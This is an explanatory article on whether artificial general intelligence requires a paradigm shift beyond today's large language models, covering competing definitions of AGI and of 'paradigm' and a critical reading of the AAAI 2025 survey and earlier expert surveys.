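# Does AGI Require a Paradigm Shift? What Experts Think, Why They Disagree, and How to Read the Surveys

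## What does it mean to say that AGI needs a new paradigm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect today's systems to reach AGI with more computing power, more data and a series of additions. Others think AGI needs a paradigm shift, a change as large as the arrival of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers, which came to dominate AI research in the 2010s). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has asked researchers a version of this question. Both "AGI" and "paradigm" have several meanings, and the answer depends on which meanings are used.

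### How today's systems work

The argument is mostly about large language models (LLMs), such as the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, which turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets automatically.

Most LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into short pieces (tokens) and represents each one as a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention compares each token with the ones before it and mixes in information from the most relevant, so "bank" gets a different representation after "river" than after "savings". Attention is powerful but requires a lot of computation, because doubling the length of the text multiplies the number of comparisons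 by about four.

Training begins with pretraining. Engineers feed the network an enormous body of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so it is about 0.7 for a token given a 50% chance and about 4.6 for one given 1%. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the error. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these all help it predict the next token.

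Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, and much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces a whole answer or a series of actions, a person or a program scores the result, and training raises the probability of whatever led to a high score, so nobody has to supply the right answer word by word. After that, developers normally freeze the weights. The system can still do better on a hard question by using more computation while it works, which is called test-time compute. It can write out a long chain of intermediate steps, or generate many candidate answers and choose among them.

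Scaling means using bigger networks, more data and more computing power without changing the method. Its appeal rests largely on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between those inputs and performance.

### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in 2001.

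Later definitions use different criteria. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. It takes these domains from a standard theory of human intelligence and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, with a particularly bad result for storing long-term memories.

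A system with frozen weights could look up whatever it needs in an outside database. If it did most paid work better than people, it would be AGI by OpenAI's definition, however it remembered things. But it would lose points for weak memory storage if it were scored on the ten domains, however much money it earned. Two experts who expect the same system could therefore disagree about whether today's approach can lead to AGI.

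Whether AGI needs a new paradigm also depends on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Two groups at Google DeepMind took their thresholds from the same 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, but chose different levels. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One can consistently think that scaling will reach the lower level but not the higher one.

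The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

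### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, described in detail in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a mature science spends most of its time in a "normal" phase, when researchers use shared theories, instruments and standards to solve puzzles they expect to be solvable. Scientists ignore anomalies, the results that don't fit, or explain them away for as long as they can. They lose confidence in the framework only when troublesome anomalies accumulate. Kuhn called this a crisis, and if a rival framework then replaces the old one, a revolution has taken place.

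The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* gives Newtonian mechanics as an example of a paradigm. For centuries, physicists used its three laws of motion to decide which problems to work on and what counted as a good solution.

The philosopher Margaret Masterman criticised Kuhn for using "paradigm" in more than one sense. In a 1970 postscript, he defined it broadly as everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, values and techniques, and narrowly as an exemplar, a particular achievement that others copy. He came to regret how casually he had introduced the term. *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education* quotes his remark that *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* could be "too nearly all things to all people".

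AI researchers have used the term even more loosely. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) at least follows Kuhn's pattern. It covers sixty years of the field, attributes one shift to the difficulty of getting knowledge into programs, and counts the rise of pretrained models such as GPT-3 as another. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, also cites Kuhn, but its example of a paradigm shift is prompting, the practice of typing instructions to large pretrained models. If prompting counts, AI has a paradigm shift every few years, and "AGI needs a new paradigm" comes close to saying that AGI needs some more good ideas, which hardly anyone would dispute.

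Kuhn's sense of "paradigm" also fits AI badly because AI methods coexist. *Programming Paradigms, Turing Completeness and Computational Thinking* (2020) points out that in Kuhn's normal science one paradigm dominates until another replaces it, whereas programming paradigms are used side by side. Similarly, a single AI product can contain a neural network, a search algorithm and hand-written rules. AI is also partly engineering, and engineers can add a component without overturning a theory.

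One part of Kuhn's account does apply well to AI. A new paradigm must solve the anomalies that discredited the old one while keeping most of the old one's ability to solve problems. A successor to LLMs that learned like a child but could not write software would have a hard time displacing them.

### Two definitions from Google DeepMind

Shah and colleagues needed a definition because they could not plan how to make AGI safe without assuming something about how people will build it. They define the current paradigm as a suite of techniques resting on three ideas: that scaling up computation and data matters, that learning and search are the main ways to turn computation and data into capabilities, and that algorithmic innovations make both more efficient. Their exemplars, in Kuhn's narrow sense, are LLMs and the 2016 Go program that combined deep reinforcement learning with search. Their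 definition also includes tools that a model calls on and "scaffolding", the ordinary software that turns a model into an agent that can carry out multi-step tasks.

They take the term "paradigm shift" from Kuhn and use it to mean that a new paradigm supplants the current one and the field abandons the old one. They argue that this is unlikely in the near future, but their conclusion depends heavily on their definition. An entirely new network design that learned from data at scale would count as an algorithmic innovation within the current paradigm. It is hard to think of a plausible successor to the transformer that would fall outside it.

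Genewein and colleagues define the current paradigm more narrowly. They mean pretraining a large transformer on human-generated data by minimising prediction error, tuning it in several stages, freezing its parameters, and then improving its performance at the time of use with longer reasoning, document retrieval and tools. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this method will not reach human-level AGI. Quoted alone, that sounds more sceptical than their full position, which divides the missing pieces into evolutions and paradigm shifts. Evolutions are topics on which a very large research community is already working with frontier-scale models, such as near-unlimited context, continual learning (lasting learning from new experience without losing old skills) and training agents to make decisions in interactive environments. They say some of these will be necessary for AGI. Paradigm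 shifts are more dramatic changes, to "completely novel architectures or optimization procedures", and they expect these will probably come only after evolution has reached its limits.

This distinction is useful, but it depends on how many people are working on an idea, which is a fact about the research community rather than the machine, and which changes over time. An exotic method becomes an evolution once enough large laboratories take it up. The boundary between the categories is also unclear. World models (internal models of how an environment behaves, which a system can use to predict the results of actions) count as a shift when the representation is explicit and as an evolution when a system integrates or develops one. Mamba, a design that could replace the transformer's attention with something that needs less computation on long texts, is classed as an evolution, although attention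 is the transformer's defining feature. The phrase "a second critical shift" even appears in the same passage, which is about evolutions.

The same technology can also count as a paradigm shift under one definition but not the other. Genewein and colleagues list a move to RL-based pretraining as a possible paradigm shift. Under the three ideas of Shah and colleagues, it would be more learning at scale, and so not a shift. Three researchers (Shane Legg, Allan Dafoe and Samuel Albanie) co-wrote both papers.

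### Four degrees of change

A yes-or-no question about paradigms throws away too much, so it is better to ask how much of the system has to change.

| Degree of change | What happens to the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling only | The method stays and the inputs grow | A larger transformer, more text, more computing power |
| Incremental extension | The core stays and developers add to it | RL after pretraining, tools, external memory |
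| New architecture or learning method within deep learning | Something replaces the core design, the training objective or the way of learning | A non-transformer network, RL in place of text prediction from the start |
| Departure from deep learning | Trained many-layered networks stop being the core | A system that reasons mainly with explicit rules or programs |

Only the last two rows count as a paradigm shift here. This line counts more changes as shifts than either of DeepMind's does. For example, replacing attention with Mamba throughout a model would qualify. The third row therefore covers a very wide range of changes, from a new sequence architecture that users would never notice to a replacement for gradient descent that would force every laboratory to rethink its methods. Someone who forecasts a paradigm shift should say which of these they mean.

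### Hard cases

Reasoning models are LLMs that developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning (RL), to work through a problem at length before answering. By the scale they are an incremental extension, because they keep the transformer and pretraining on text, although they felt like a break when they arrived. Shah and colleagues likewise put chatbots and reasoners "on the same spectrum". The classification gets harder as RL takes up a larger share of training. Genewein and colleagues report that the later training stages, often built on artificial RL tasks, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use. If pretraining shrank to a short warm-up, RL would have become the learning method rather than an addition to it, but no particular percentage marks when that change happens.

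An LLM that writes a program, runs it and reads the result seems easier to classify. The network itself doesn't change, so this is an extension, and Genewein and colleagues also count code interpreters as evolutions. Yet the system now combines a neural network with explicit programs, which is what "neurosymbolic AI" usually means, and many people see neurosymbolic AI as the rival to plain LLMs. Whether "an LLM" has solved the problem depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because the components are getting hard to separate. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, similar to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

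A formal proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Combined with an LLM, it can inspect finished proofs and reject the bad ones. It can also supply the score in reinforcement learning, so that the model isn't rewarded for proofs that only sound right. Both uses extend the current paradigm. If a logical search procedure does the reasoning and the network only suggests where to look next, the system starts to look like a departure from deep learning. However, Shah and colleagues count a Go program built from networks and search among the founding examples of the current paradigm. The classification depends on which component does most of the reasoning, and outsiders may find that hard to measure.

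The hardest case to classify is a model whose weights keep changing in use. Genewein and colleagues class continual learning as an evolution, even though frozen parameters are part of the recipe they describe. Giving the model a notebook to write to and read from is plainly an extension, because the weights don't change. Running ordinary gradient descent every night on the day's conversations is arguably one too, because only the schedule is new. But if the nightly updates wiped out earlier skills and fixing that required a different learning rule, that would be a new learning method and hence a paradigm shift. Whether a need for continual learning means AGI needs a new paradigm therefore depends on what makes continual learning work, which is an open research problem.

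A single imaginary system could combine these cases. Its builders pretrained a transformer on text, used ten times as much computing power for RL, connected it to Lean and let its weights change every night. It passes any reasonable test of AGI. Two engineers who worked on it agree about every line of the code but disagree about whether the paradigm changed. One thinks it didn't, because every part descends from the LLMs of the early 2020s. The other thinks it did, because, unlike GPT-3, the system gained most of its abilities through trial and error and never stops learning.

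No further experiment would help them. This fits Kuhn's view that scientists judge new work by its similarity to exemplars, and that this similarity can't be reduced to rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that even people who share a framework and agree that accuracy and simplicity are virtues can weigh those virtues differently.

Only part of the dispute is verbal, though. Sarma and colleagues found that definitions account for some of the disagreement about AGI, but that much of it remains even when people share the same definitions and information. For example, before the system exists, the two engineers could disagree about a factual question, whether nightly updates will wreck its earlier skills, and one of them will turn out to be wrong.

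### Is AGI too vague for the question to have an answer?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared term creates an "Illusion of Consensus", in which people talk as though they had a common goal when they do not. They also think vague goals make bad science, because a claim about an undefined target is hard to refute. They list eight things that "generality" can mean in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system performs to how surprising people find its performance. They propose replacing the single goal with many specific ones. If they are right, the question of whether AGI needs a new paradigm is too vague to answer until someone specifies which goal they mean.

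The objection works against the question in its usual form but less well against narrower versions, and Burnell and colleagues show what one could look like. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give a broad set of unpublished tasks to a system and, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what share of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. It would therefore distinguish a system that is above the human median in all ten from one that is excellent at nine and very poor at the other.

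Much of this is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues concede that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. Much of the argument about paradigms is about learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also gives the older *Levels of AGI* framework only partial marks for testability, because that framework describes what future tests should be like without supplying any. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would add that choosing which abilities count is a value judgement, even when the results are reported as percentiles.

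The ten-faculty framework deliberately measures what a system can do, not how it does it. Researchers could use it to show that AGI had arrived, but they would still have to examine the system's inner workings to see which degree of change had produced it. Burnell and colleagues note that developers often do not disclose the inner workings of new systems.

The question can still be made definite. For example, will a transformer pretrained on text reach the human median in all ten faculties by 2030, if its weights stay frozen after training and its developers can attach any tools they like? Success would show that AGI in that sense needs no paradigm shift, but failure would be much less informative, because the same method might succeed in 2032.

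## What have surveys of AI researchers found?

Surveys have rarely asked AI researchers a question that exact. The best-known ones ask when AI will reach some level of ability. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, for example, is the latest in a long AI Impacts series known mainly for its date forecasts. Few surveys ask what kind of system will reach that level. The most quoted of these is from AAAI (2025), the scientific society mentioned at the start.

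### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 AAAI published a long report on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi of IBM, its president at the time, chose 24 experienced researchers to write it. AAAI also surveyed its wider community on the report's 17 topics and got 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students. By region, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. The report's introduction does not give the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

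Seventy-six percent of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The sentence reporting this result quotes only those phrases, not the whole question, and says the answers suggest "doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient".

The answers don't support that addition. A respondent who ticked "very unlikely" has rejected only the first of the four degrees of change, scaling with no change of method. One such respondent might expect AGI to come from a large transformer with far more reinforcement learning and a good external memory, while another might think neural networks are a dead end. Only the second thinks AGI needs a paradigm shift. The 76% includes some mixture of these views, and nobody can tell from the published figure how many respondents hold each.

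The phrase "current AI approaches" also covers more than LLMs. Much of AAAI's community works on other current approaches, such as planners, logic solvers and robots that learn by trial and error. A respondent who answered "very unlikely" with all of these in mind was making a strong claim about the whole field, stronger than that of someone who read the phrase as "bigger chatbots". The quoted wording sets no deadline, so "unlikely" could mean "not in the next ten years" or "not ever".

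The answers are also getting old. AAAI published them five months before GPT-5 came out, and reasoning models were still new while the panel worked. Some respondents may have changed their minds since then, in either direction.

### How many people are behind the 76%?

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, so not every percentage is out of all 475. Slightly over 55% of them answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body that acts in the world). *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter on hype, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports that 36% answered its questions. The ethics chapter gives no share, but its percentages, such as 49.38% (79 out of 160) and 71.88% (115 out of 160), fit a group of about 160 people, which would be about a third of the total.

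The number of people who answered the AGI questions is unclear, even from press reports of the 76% figure. If the share of respondents who answered them was between the 31% for embodied AI and the 55% for reasoning, then 147 to 261 people answered, and 76% of them would be roughly 112 to 198 people. About a fifth of all respondents worked in corporate research. If the same was true of those who answered on AGI, only 28 to 50 of them worked at companies, and some of those companies may not have been involved in building large models.

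The main problem is self-selection, not the small sample. A random sample of 147 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, which would still leave a large majority. But these respondents chose to answer the survey and then chose the topic, and the embodied AI and hype chapters both warn readers to bear the second choice in mind. It is hard to say which way that choice would push the AGI result, since both AGI enthusiasts and people tired of hearing about AGI have a reason to pick the topic.

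Most of the 475 respondents would probably still call success unlikely if everyone had answered the AGI questions. To change that result, the people who skipped those questions would have to think quite differently from those who answered. If 147 people answered, the majority would hold as long as at least 39% of the others agreed. If 261 answered, 19% would be enough. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the 475 resemble AI researchers in general.

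The hype chapter also contains a small error. It reports 59% support for a public record of predictions about AI, but its breakdown of 40% who agree and 29% who strongly agree adds up to 69%. This is a reason not to rely on single percentage points anywhere in the report, though it doesn't cast doubt on the AGI result in particular.

### How much symbolic AI does reasoning need?

A second AAAI question bears more directly on a paradigm shift. AAAI asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Symbolic AI, the leading approach before neural networks overtook it, represents knowledge as explicit rules and logical relations and draws conclusions by applying them. Of those who answered, 61.8% put the minimum at half or more.

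This result is hard to interpret because it is not obvious what the percentage is a percentage of. It could mean that most researchers want AI to return at least halfway to its older methods, which would be a very large change. But the answer depends on how respondents measured a system's symbolic share. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, which first appeared in *Nature*, describes the Program-Aided Language model, in which an LLM translates a problem into Python code, the code computes the answer, and the LLM puts the answer back into words. This system is half symbolic if measured by components, but almost entirely neural if measured by computation, because running a short program takes very little computation compared with running the LLM. Two respondents who admired it could therefore have given very different answers to AAAI's question.

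According to AAAI, 61.8% of respondents said at least half, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less, so nobody answered between 25% and 50%. The form probably offered steps of 25 points. If so, about 37% of respondents chose exactly half, but people who think both kinds of AI matter and have no real estimate might also choose that answer. Only a quarter of respondents clearly wanted a mostly symbolic system.

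Other answers from the same group weigh against a strict return to logic. AAAI asked which properties a process must have to count as reasoning. Most respondents chose the ability to incorporate knowledge (77.5%) and the ability to provide explanations (72.5%). Only 37.4% required guaranteed correctness, and 23.7% required the use of a formal system and solver. Someone can believe that reasoning needs no formal solver and that human-level reasoning needs a lot of symbolic machinery, but the combination is a little strange. AAAI attributes the low figures to the recent popularity of informal, "plausible" reasoning in generative AI, and suggests that the successes of formal methods deserve better publicity. The chapter's chairs have a stake in the matter, since they include researchers who have spent their careers on automated reasoning.

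The respondents also had a stake in the question, since 79% of those who answered on this topic called reasoning relevant to their own research. In the same group, 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important (6 or 7 out of 7). Integration is a less drastic proposal than replacement, but it could mean anything from an LLM with a calculator to a departure from deep learning, depending on what does the integrating.

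The embodied AI questions have a similar limit. Three-quarters of those who answered agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Sceptics sometimes argue for embodiment because a body gives a system experience of the world that text cannot. But a researcher can think robots are important to study without thinking that AGI needs a body, and AAAI did not ask about the two separately.

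### Where does the figure of 84% come from?

RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) gives a higher number than the 76%, reporting that 84% of AI professionals believe neural networks alone are not enough for AGI. It attributes this to the AAAI survey but does not say where in the survey's results the number appears.

The question seems to be real. Scientific American reports that AAAI asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, and that the "vast majority said no", but it gives no percentage. The other article gives the 84% figure without a source. The two accounts agree well enough to make 84% plausible, but the figure is secondhand, and anyone who quotes it should say so.

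Even if the 84% figure is right, it doesn't necessarily mean that 84% of respondents favour leaving deep learning behind. Someone who expects AGI to be an LLM with a code interpreter or a proof checker could also answer that neural networks alone are not enough.

Scientific American then says that most respondents wanted a "heavy dose" of symbolic AI instead. This appears to refer to the 61.8% from the reasoning chapter. The article presents it as part of the answer to the question about neural networks, but the symbolic AI question was about human-level reasoning, and only about 55% of respondents took that part of the survey.

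### How the press reported the result

TechSpot stayed fairly close to the original, reporting that 76% of researchers thought adding computing power and data to current AI models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Its only clear change was to give the figure as a share of all 475 respondents.

The most common change was to replace "current AI approaches" with "large language models". The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, makes this change, although the article correctly refers to scaling existing AI systems. RTInsights makes it in the article itself, writing that a "significant majority" doubts that large language models will lead to AGI.

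Most readers think of LLMs when they think of AI, but this shorthand changes the claim in two ways. First, it narrows the doubt. Readers will conclude that the experts have lost faith in LLMs in particular, and perhaps prefer an existing rival, when the question covered the rivals too. Second, if the words "scaling up" are also dropped, the doubt becomes broader. "Bigger LLMs won't be enough", which is compatible with incremental progress, turns into "LLMs won't be enough", however much developers add to them. That is a sceptic's position, and AAAI's question doesn't support it.

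Brodsky goes further in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM. He summarises the survey as showing that most researchers think deep learning alone isn't enough, and that AI must add structured reasoning and a better grasp of cause and effect. He then quotes Rossi, who led the study and works for IBM, making much the same argument in her own name, and describes IBM's work on systems that combine neural networks with rules. The survey's most prominent interpreter has a view on the question, and her employer is investing in one of the possible answers. This doesn't mean that anybody tampered with the responses.

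Gizmodo told its readers that hundreds of researchers think the field is pursuing AGI "the wrong way". The least accurate headline is Ticong's (2025) *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, in which 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". Those researchers were judging one method of reaching AGI, not the goal itself. In the same AAAI survey, 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until researchers know how to control such systems fully, which would be odd if they thought AGI was unattainable. Only 23% put the direct pursuit of AGI ahead of designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, but that question was about priorities, and someone could think AGI entirely achievable and still be among the other 77%.

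### Two earlier surveys

The oldest useful survey of researchers about the route to AGI dates from 2012 and 2013, when few of them expected language models to matter. Müller and Bostrom published it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Like OpenAI's definition of AGI, this one is based on the jobs a machine can do.

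They first asked which research approaches might contribute the most to such a machine, and respondents could choose any number of 17 options. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind, with separate parts for functions such as memory and perception) and algorithms from computational neuroscience tied for second with 42.0%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3%, large datasets 35.5% and logic-based systems 21.3%.

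These last approaches, neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, are the ingredients of the current paradigm, and deep learning was beginning its rise just as the survey was taken. Each got well over a third of the votes, but more respondents chose the study of human minds and brains. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to which methods would drive the next decade of progress. It would be unfair to call it a failed forecast, however, because the question was about a machine that can do most human jobs, and the last step towards AGI could still come from cognitive science.

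Nearly a third of respondents (32.5%) ticked "other method(s) currently completely unknown". This is the survey's closest measure of support for a paradigm shift, but it is weak evidence because those respondents could also tick known methods. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant connection between the approaches people chose and the dates they predicted.

There are good reasons not to read too much into the list. The paper calls it an "eclectic mix" and says the particular options don't matter much. It was included partly to make respondents think about what the task involves before they were asked for a date. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven said later in the form that high-level machine intelligence would never reach a 50% probability, which suggests that some respondents didn't take the list very literally.

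The sample was also unusual. Of 549 people invited, 170 responded, and 115 of those had attended conferences that the survey's authors organised or hosted, either on the philosophy and theory of AI or on AGI itself. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group but 29% among people on a list of the field's 100 most cited living authors. The groups did not differ significantly on most approaches. The exception was whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software. It was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and none of the highly cited authors.

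Ten years later, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* asked directly about scaling. Michael, Holtzman, Parrish and colleagues ran this survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, in May and June 2022. It covered a narrower field, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and from which LLMs came. Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques, with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP.

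This result is in one respect more striking than AAAI's, because the great majority of specialists rejected the statement even though it allowed for a century of growth in resources and covered only language problems. But the statement was also very strong, since "practically any important problem" leaves little room for exceptions. And the survey took place months before the release of ChatGPT, so the respondents were judging much weaker systems.

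The Metasurvey also asked respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer. On average, they expected 47% to agree with the statement about scaling, almost three times the true share. If researchers continued overestimating support for scaling, that may help explain why so many reporters saw AAAI's 76% as a revolt against the consensus. On this evidence, pure scaling was a minority view among NLP specialists before the chatbot boom.

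### Has anyone repeated the question?

No survey from later in 2025 or from 2026 appears to have repeated AAAI's question, so there is no direct test of whether opinion has changed. Tech Brew (2025) reported on another survey of AI researchers that April, but the results it describes cover how fast AI should develop, what data companies should be free to train on, and whether AGI is inevitable. Believing that AGI is inevitable doesn't imply a view about which method will produce it.

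*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) deals with the route more directly but is not a survey. It came out of roundtables held in February and March 2025 by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American body that promotes computing research. The CCC asked first AAAI Fellows (senior members honoured by the society) and then other AI researchers to propose and discuss future directions for the field. People invited to propose new directions will usually do so, and the report doesn't attribute its ideas to the participants, only to its writers. It can show which alternatives interest experienced researchers, but not how many of them think AGI depends on one.

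The survey questions that researchers have answered so far are much less precise than they could be. A better survey would not be hard to design. It could define AGI, describe the four degrees of change, and ask respondents for the probability that each degree would be enough to reach AGI by a given year. It could then report the results separately for students, academics and people who train large models.

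| Survey | What it asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Which approaches might contribute most to a machine that can do most human jobs? (Any number of choices) | 170 of 549 people invited | Cognitive science 47.9%; neural networks 39.6%; completely unknown methods 32.5% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | Will scaled-up established techniques solve practically any important NLP problem, given this century's resources? | NLP researchers | 17% agreed |
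| AAAI, published 2025 | How likely is "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI? | Unclear; 147 to 261 people if the share matched other topics | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AAAI, published 2025 | What minimum percentage of symbolic techniques does human-level reasoning require? | About 261 people | 61.8% said at least half |
| AAAI, as RTInsights reported it | Are neural networks alone enough for AGI? | Unclear | 84% said no (secondhand figure) |

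## How far can such surveys be trusted?

Surveys of the same people can produce very different headlines, depending on the question. Imagine 100 experts who all think AGI is achievable. Twenty think scaling alone will be enough, and 45 think it will take incremental extensions. 25 expect it to need a new architecture or learning method within deep learning, and 10 expect a departure from deep learning.

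| Question | Answer | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Will scaling alone be enough? | 80 say no | "80% doubt scaling alone" |
| Can the current paradigm get there, with additions? | 65 say yes | "65% think the current paradigm can get there" |
| Does AGI need a paradigm shift? | 35 say yes | "A third of experts want a new paradigm" |
| Does AI have to leave deep learning behind? | 10 say yes | "10% reject deep learning" |

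All four headlines are accurate. Most of the confusion comes from the 45 people who expect extensions, because they count as doubters if the question is about scaling alone but as believers if it is about the current paradigm. AAAI's 76% is comparable to the 80% here who doubt scaling alone, not to the 35% who doubt the current paradigm.

Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose the 100 experts all give the same probabilities: 20% that scaling alone is enough, 45% that it takes extensions, 25% that it takes a new method within deep learning and 10% that it takes a departure. They would all call success through scaling alone "unlikely", and the headline would be "100% doubt scaling alone", even though they all give the current paradigm, with or without extensions, a 65% chance. The average probabilities match the divided group's, but the share of doubters has risen from 80% to 100%.

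### How much does wording matter in practice?

A framing effect is a change in survey answers caused by how a question is asked. The best evidence on framing effects in this field comes from AI Impacts, which gives different versions of a question to random subsets of its respondents. Its surveys are about dates rather than methods, but the effects are large enough to be a concern for both kinds of survey.

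*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first edition. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 edition and compare it with the earlier ones. (A newer edition covers 1,580 researchers.)

| Edition | Whom AI Impacts invited | Responses | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
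| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns describe what sounds like the same event. Respondents estimated when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and, in a separate question, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In 2023 the second date was 69 years later than the first, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks.

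Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, but both questions included an instruction to think about feasibility, "not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption. Others may not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation". The questions also appeared in different contexts. Respondents reached the one on all occupations after giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then naming a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

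A second experiment varied only the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, and their median answer was 20 years away. The other half gave the probability that this would happen within fixed periods. Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that their median for 20 years was 30%, when it should have been about 50% if the form didn't matter. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each group, the first group's forecast reached 50% at 17 years and the second's at 34. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

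The method of combining answers matters too. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set. They then averaged the curves, and 2047 is the year when the average probability reaches 50%. People often call this the median expert's forecast, but a mean can differ a lot from a median. If three experts give 5%, 10% and 90% for some year, their mean is 35% but their median is 10%.

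Adamczewski got 2073 from the same data by using medians and merging the questions about tasks and occupations. He is only moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, and much less confident about using medians. He also found evidence that the date for tasks, which is earlier, has had far more publicity than the date for occupations.

Researchers also disagree more than a single date suggests. The middle 70% of respondents put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 20 years anywhere from 4% to 75%. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked a subset of respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much". Researchers seem to overestimate how typical their own views are, much as NLP specialists misjudged their colleagues' confidence in scaling.

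One question in the 2023 survey comes closer to the dispute about paradigms. It asked, for each of five inputs, how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of that input. Respondents thought that the falling cost of computing had mattered most, and researcher effort and better algorithms least, but they considered all five important. This gives some support to the idea that scaling drove progress, though less to the idea that it was the only cause. However, so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

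### When the report describes a different question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists. It also includes superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the survey, wrote in its 2025 announcement of the first results that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer.

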